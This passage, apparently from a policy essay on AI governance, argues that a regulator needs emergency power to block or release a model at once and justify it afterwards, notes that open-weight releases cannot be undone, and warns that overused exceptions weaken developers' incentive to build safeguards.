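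Public mandates, consultations and appeals may take too long in an emergency. A dangerous model could spread within hours, and a pandemic would keep spreading during a hearing. The body therefore needs the power to block or release a model immediately and justify its decision afterwards, for instance by publishing its reasons within a week and letting the order lapse after 30 days unless a court or legislature confirms it. If people can download the model, only the power to block can work this way, because nobody can undo a release.

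Emergency powers are easy to overuse. In the worked example, developers kept building safeguards when they expected an exception 10% of the time, but would have stopped if they had expected one most of the time. The law should define an emergency in advance, and someone other than the minister who wants the model should decide whether an emergency exists.
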